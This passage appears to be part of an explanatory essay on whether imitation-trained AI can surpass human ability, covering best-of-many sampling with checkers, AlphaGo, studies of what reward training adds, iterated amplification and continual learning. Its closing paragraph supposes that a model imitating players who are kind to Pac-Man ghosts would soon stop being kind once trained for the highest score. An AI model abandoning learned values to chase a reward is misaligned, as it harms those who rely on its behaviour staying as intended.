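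The arithmetic, maze and orbit experiments also used correct answers from a program, so their models had no human limits to copy. A model that adds 100-digit numbers shows that a rule can extend, but it isn't evidence about whether a competence chooser would extend too. Researchers could test that by training a model on sums in which mistakes become more common as the numbers get longer, then counting its mistakes on still longer sums.

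## What changes when search or rewards are added to an imitator

Developers trained the strongest AI systems of 2025 and 2026 with rewards as well as imitation and let them compute for a long time before answering, so these systems' results don't show how far imitation alone can go.

In July 2025, a version of Google's Gemini model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad*, mentions new reinforcement learning methods, several lines of reasoning explored in parallel, a collection of good solutions and some general hints. It gives no measure of how much each contributed.

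In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe training a trillion-parameter model. They first rewarded a base model for correct answers without giving it any human-written reasoning to copy, though it had already learned from a vast amount of human text. They then collected the shortest correct solutions it had produced, removed redundant steps and fine-tuned the original base model on what was left. Two more stages of reward training followed. They report that the resulting model is competitive with frontier models on seven hard maths benchmarks.

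### AlphaGo in parts

Imitation, rewards and search are easier to separate in AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, first trained a network to predict moves in games between strong players on a Go server. It chose the same move as the player 57% of the time. They then had the network play against earlier versions of itself and rewarded it for winning. The full program also searched through possible continuations.

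| Version | Search | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on human moves | No | About 1,520 Elo |
| Same network after self-play | No | Beat the first network in over 80% of games |
| Full program on one machine | Yes | About 2,890 Elo |

On the Elo scale, a player who wins 80% of games against an opponent is rated about 240 points higher. The full program was rated about 1,370 points above the imitator, roughly level with Fan Hui, the European champion, who was rated 2,908. A version running on many machines beat him 5–0.

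Part of that lead came from self-play, because the search relied on a second network that had learned from self-play games to estimate who was winning. The network trained to imitate human moves was still useful. It worked better than the stronger self-play network at suggesting moves for the search to consider, perhaps because people consider a more varied set of good moves.

A later version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. Its network learned to predict the moves that its own search chose, and the search then used the improved network. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) reported that this network reached 3,055 Elo without search and 5,185 with it. So a network can learn much of what a search finds, and then play better than a professional without searching.

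### A hundred tries and a checker

A simple way to add search to a language model is to have it try a problem many times and keep an answer that passes a check. If each try has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 tries succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{100}\approx 99.4\%$$

An imitator of people who usually fail at a problem could solve it almost every time if given 100 tries, with no change to its parameters. People would benefit from 100 tries too, but a model can make them faster and more cheaply.

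The calculation assumes the checker is reliable. Suppose it accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. In 1,000 tries, it would accept about 50 correct answers and 48 wrong ones, so the first answer it accepts would be right only 51% of the time. More tries wouldn't raise that percentage. If the checker accepted only 0.1% of wrong answers, the figure would be 98%. Software can check a formal proof or run tests on a program, but no comparable test exists for an essay or an economic policy.

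The tries must also be independent, each with a 5% chance of success. A model that always solves the same 5 questions out of 100 and never solves the others also has a 5% success rate, but it still scores 5% after 100 tries on each question. A model with a 10% chance on half of the questions and no chance on the rest scores about 50% after 100 tries.

### Do rewards add ability or bring it out?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used repeated tries to measure what reward training changes. It compared models before and after training that rewarded results a program can check, such as a correct final answer. The measure was pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ tries.

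An invented example with two problems shows why the number of tries matters.

| | Before reward training | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one try | 30% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one try | 1% | 0% |
| Average score with 1 try | 15.5% | 45% |
| Average score with 256 tries | 96% | 50% |

Reward training has nearly tripled the score on a single try, but the model can no longer solve problem B. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in maths, programming and questions about images. The reward-trained models did better with one try, but the base models they were trained from overtook them after tens or hundreds of tries. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead after 128 tries. On a set of competition problems, the base model could solve nearly everything that the reward-trained one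 could.

With so many tries, a model might reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models rarely solved. On a set of school maths questions, the base model solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with at least one valid line of reasoning. Lucky guesses therefore can't explain most of its success there.

In one study, researchers concluded that the reward training they tested makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce, but doesn't give it new reasoning. Training a model on a stronger model's written reasoning did let it solve problems it couldn't solve before. In this comparison, imitation added more ability than rewards did, because the demonstrator was better than the learner.

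One cause of the limit is the way a common training method, GRPO, uses rewards. It samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the group's average $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive $\hat A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $\hat A_i$ less likely. If every answer in the group is wrong, every $\hat A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. On a problem that the model solves once in a thousand tries, all the answers in a group of eight are wrong 99.2% of the time.

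Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get round this by fine-tuning models on a teacher's solutions to problems near or beyond their limit. Each of three rounds used 20 such problems, followed by ordinary reward training. The average score with 256 tries was 9.8 percentage points above the original models', while reward training alone lowered it by 0.5 points. The method extends what the models can do, but it depends on a teacher who can already solve the problems.

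### Evidence that rewards can build something new

Other researchers argued that Yue and colleagues had stopped too early. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), a 2025 project called ProRL presented evidence that longer reward training lets models solve problems they previously couldn't solve even with extensive sampling. But it's difficult to tell whether an ordinary language model's method is new or was somewhere in its pretraining text.

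Abdulsalam and colleagues designed a simple artificial task so that they would know everything a model had learned. They trained it on rules for rewriting strings of letters, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". The model then had to reduce a long string to a single letter. On the harder problems, applying the rules one at a time took more text than the model could write, so it needed shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" with "a" in one step. The reward depended only on the output's format and the final letter.

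Before reward training, the model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 tries at each. Afterwards, it could usually solve them within 16 tries. The researchers also trained a copy of the model to imitate its own successful answers. It improved faster at first but then levelled off, because successful answers can include invalid steps, which the model learns to imitate too. GRPO compares successes with failures, so it discourages steps that are more common in failures. The researchers got a similar result when they trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logical circuits.

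This is good evidence that rewards can do more than select from answers the model would already give in practice. The new shortcuts still consisted of steps the model knew. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) likewise argues that reward training builds complex reasoning out of simpler tasks a model can already solve. But *Select and Improve* (2026) found a case where knowing the separate skills wasn't enough. Reward training extended a model's ability to chain problems together only if its earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains.

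A score of zero also depends on the number of tries. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem on each try will fail 1,024 times in a row about 90% of the time. Reward training might turn that chance into a reliable skill, and whether the skill counts as new depends partly on the definition of "new".

### What happens in released models

The effect looks much smaller in released models. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared the physics and maths scores of 20 reward-trained models with those of the versions they started from. It divided each change in score into three parts: finishing answers within the length limit, getting more of the finished answers right, and solving problems that the earlier version got wrong in all eight tries. The third part never added more than 2.1 percentage points.

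Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the reward-trained model had solved. Just 3.5% of these successes held up after more sampling or a closer reading. The 20 models included a later version of ProRL, whose entire gain on physics came from finishing within the length limit used in its training. Across the models, training length had little relation to the number of new problems they could reliably solve.

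However, these models are a poor test of what rewards add to pure imitation. All of them started from models that already wrote out long reasoning, and many of those starting models had learned to do so by imitating DeepSeek's reward-trained R1. Abilities R1 had gained from rewards would therefore count as abilities of the starting model.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used reward training to raise a 4-billion-parameter base model's score on 120 competition problems from 10% to 19.3%. They then let the base model write the answers, but used the reward-trained model's first choice of token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This replaced about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement.

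Just making the base model begin its answer with "Alright" recovered 35%. The word contains no mathematics, so it probably moves the model towards a more careful way of working, much as a prompt can imply a more competent writer. The later replacements mattered more, and simple rules such as inserting "Wait" didn't reproduce their effect. As in AlphaGo, the imitator supplied useful variety, and with 256 tries the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the reward-trained model.

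The two sides may be describing different stages of training. Tang, Cao and colleagues found that their trillion-parameter model first learned to solve new problems, then spent longer becoming more reliable at them. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems became solvable during training but more stopped being solvable, so the total fell despite the gains.

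In the models studied so far, reward training seems mostly to make existing abilities more reliable, and sometimes to combine known steps into new methods. Neither finding implies a limit at the human level, because the studies compare trained models with their base models, not with people. If a base model succeeds once in a thousand tries at a problem no person can solve, making that success reliable would produce a superhuman result without adding a new ability. The results confirm that a base model can be capable of more than its usual answers show, which is also why fine-tuning might remove a competence limit.

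### Teams of copies

Copies of an imitator can also help one another. Suppose a model answers questions as Ana would if she had an hour. Ana can't read a thousand reports in that time, but she could split a question about them into ten parts and give each to a copy of herself, and each copy could do the same. With three rounds of splitting, the team has

$$1+10+100+1{,}000=1{,}111$$

members. An idealised version of this is called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person can put questions to a machine that answers exactly as she would if she had the same kind of machine to consult, and so on without end.

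The team could answer questions that Ana can't, though no member is more capable than she is. But if the final answer requires all 1,111 members to be right and each is wrong 1% of the time, the team succeeds about once in 71,000 attempts. Having five copies do each job and taking a majority vote would raise the success rate to about 99% if their mistakes were independent, but copies of Ana share her misconceptions.

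Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a way to train a single model to do the work of such a team. Their method, iterated amplification, repeats a cycle:

1. A person splits a question into smaller ones.
2. Copies of the current model answer those.
3. The person combines their replies into an answer.
4. The model trains to predict that answer directly.

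At first the model's replies don't help the person, so it learns to imitate what the person can do alone. Once it can answer simple questions, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, and the model then learns to imitate those answers. Each step is imitation, so proofs that an imitator stays close to its demonstrator could still apply. But the demonstrator is now a person helped by a team of models, and it improves as the model does.

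AlphaGo Zero also trained its network to predict the output of the network combined with search, which was stronger than the network alone. The rules of Go determined who had won, whereas iterated amplification has no outside measure of success and depends on the person splitting questions well and combining the answers sensibly.

The researchers tested the method on five artificial tasks, with a fixed program in place of the person. In one, the model had to work out where an item would end up after the same shuffle of 64 items had been applied up to 64 times. You can find the result of 64 shuffles by asking about 32 shuffles twice, so it takes only six doublings to get from one shuffle to 64. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while the other model needed tens of millions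 of correct answers.

Christiano and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that people can split up real problems. The training questions must also cover all the smaller questions that come up when a problem is split. Work on economic policy or a new scientific theory may not divide into parts that someone can handle without understanding the whole.

### Learning over months

Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that imitation can't copy how people learn over months of study. The human brain and AlphaZero, a later program in the AlphaGo line, both keep changing as they learn, and each change affects what they can learn next. An imitator's parameters stop changing when training ends, so to imitate six months of study, it would have to reproduce the effects of all those changes without updating its parameters.

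In the comments on his post, Byrnes imagined training a language model on text with all linear algebra removed, then putting several linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. He predicted that the model couldn't answer difficult questions that go beyond the books. To understand eigenvectors, it would first have to understand matrices and matrix multiplication, and it has only a fixed number of layers to do all this for each token. By contrast, when a student spends weeks on the books, the earlier chapters change the student's brain before the student reads the later ones.

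Another participant replied that the model can work over several passes. It can write down what it has worked out, and its first layers can use that explanation when it produces later tokens. The stored internal states from earlier text could then serve much the same function as changed parameters. Byrnes answered that such notes only add to the textbook, and that the model still has to make sense of them from the beginning for every token.

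The other participant agreed that current models are bad at this and wasn't sure pretraining would ever teach it. But they thought reward training might teach a model to write explanations that suit its own early layers, and to try a different explanation when one doesn't help. They also thought that automating AI research might not require learning anything as deep as linear algebra, because so many useful ideas are already in the training data. A third person found Byrnes's argument convincing.

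Nobody in the discussion knew of anyone who had run the linear algebra experiment. The Python test on models trained on old text was fairly similar. Those models had very limited success, which fits Byrnes's prediction, but they were small and saw a few examples rather than a textbook.

A related discussion considered an imitator that is shown AlphaZero improving at chess from beginner level to a rating of 2500, and must then continue the improvement to 3500 with its own parameters fixed. One participant was sure this would fail. Another thought a future imitator could do it if it had a chess simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero would.

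Byrnes leaves open the possibility that language models could become superintelligent. Developers could add a procedure that keeps updating a model's parameters, as researchers did when they trained models on their own answers to longer sums. The model could then keep learning, but the argument that a good imitator behaves like a person might no longer apply. For instance, a model that imitates Pac-Man players who are kind to the ghosts would also be kind to them. If it were then trained to get the highest score, it would probably soon stop being kind.
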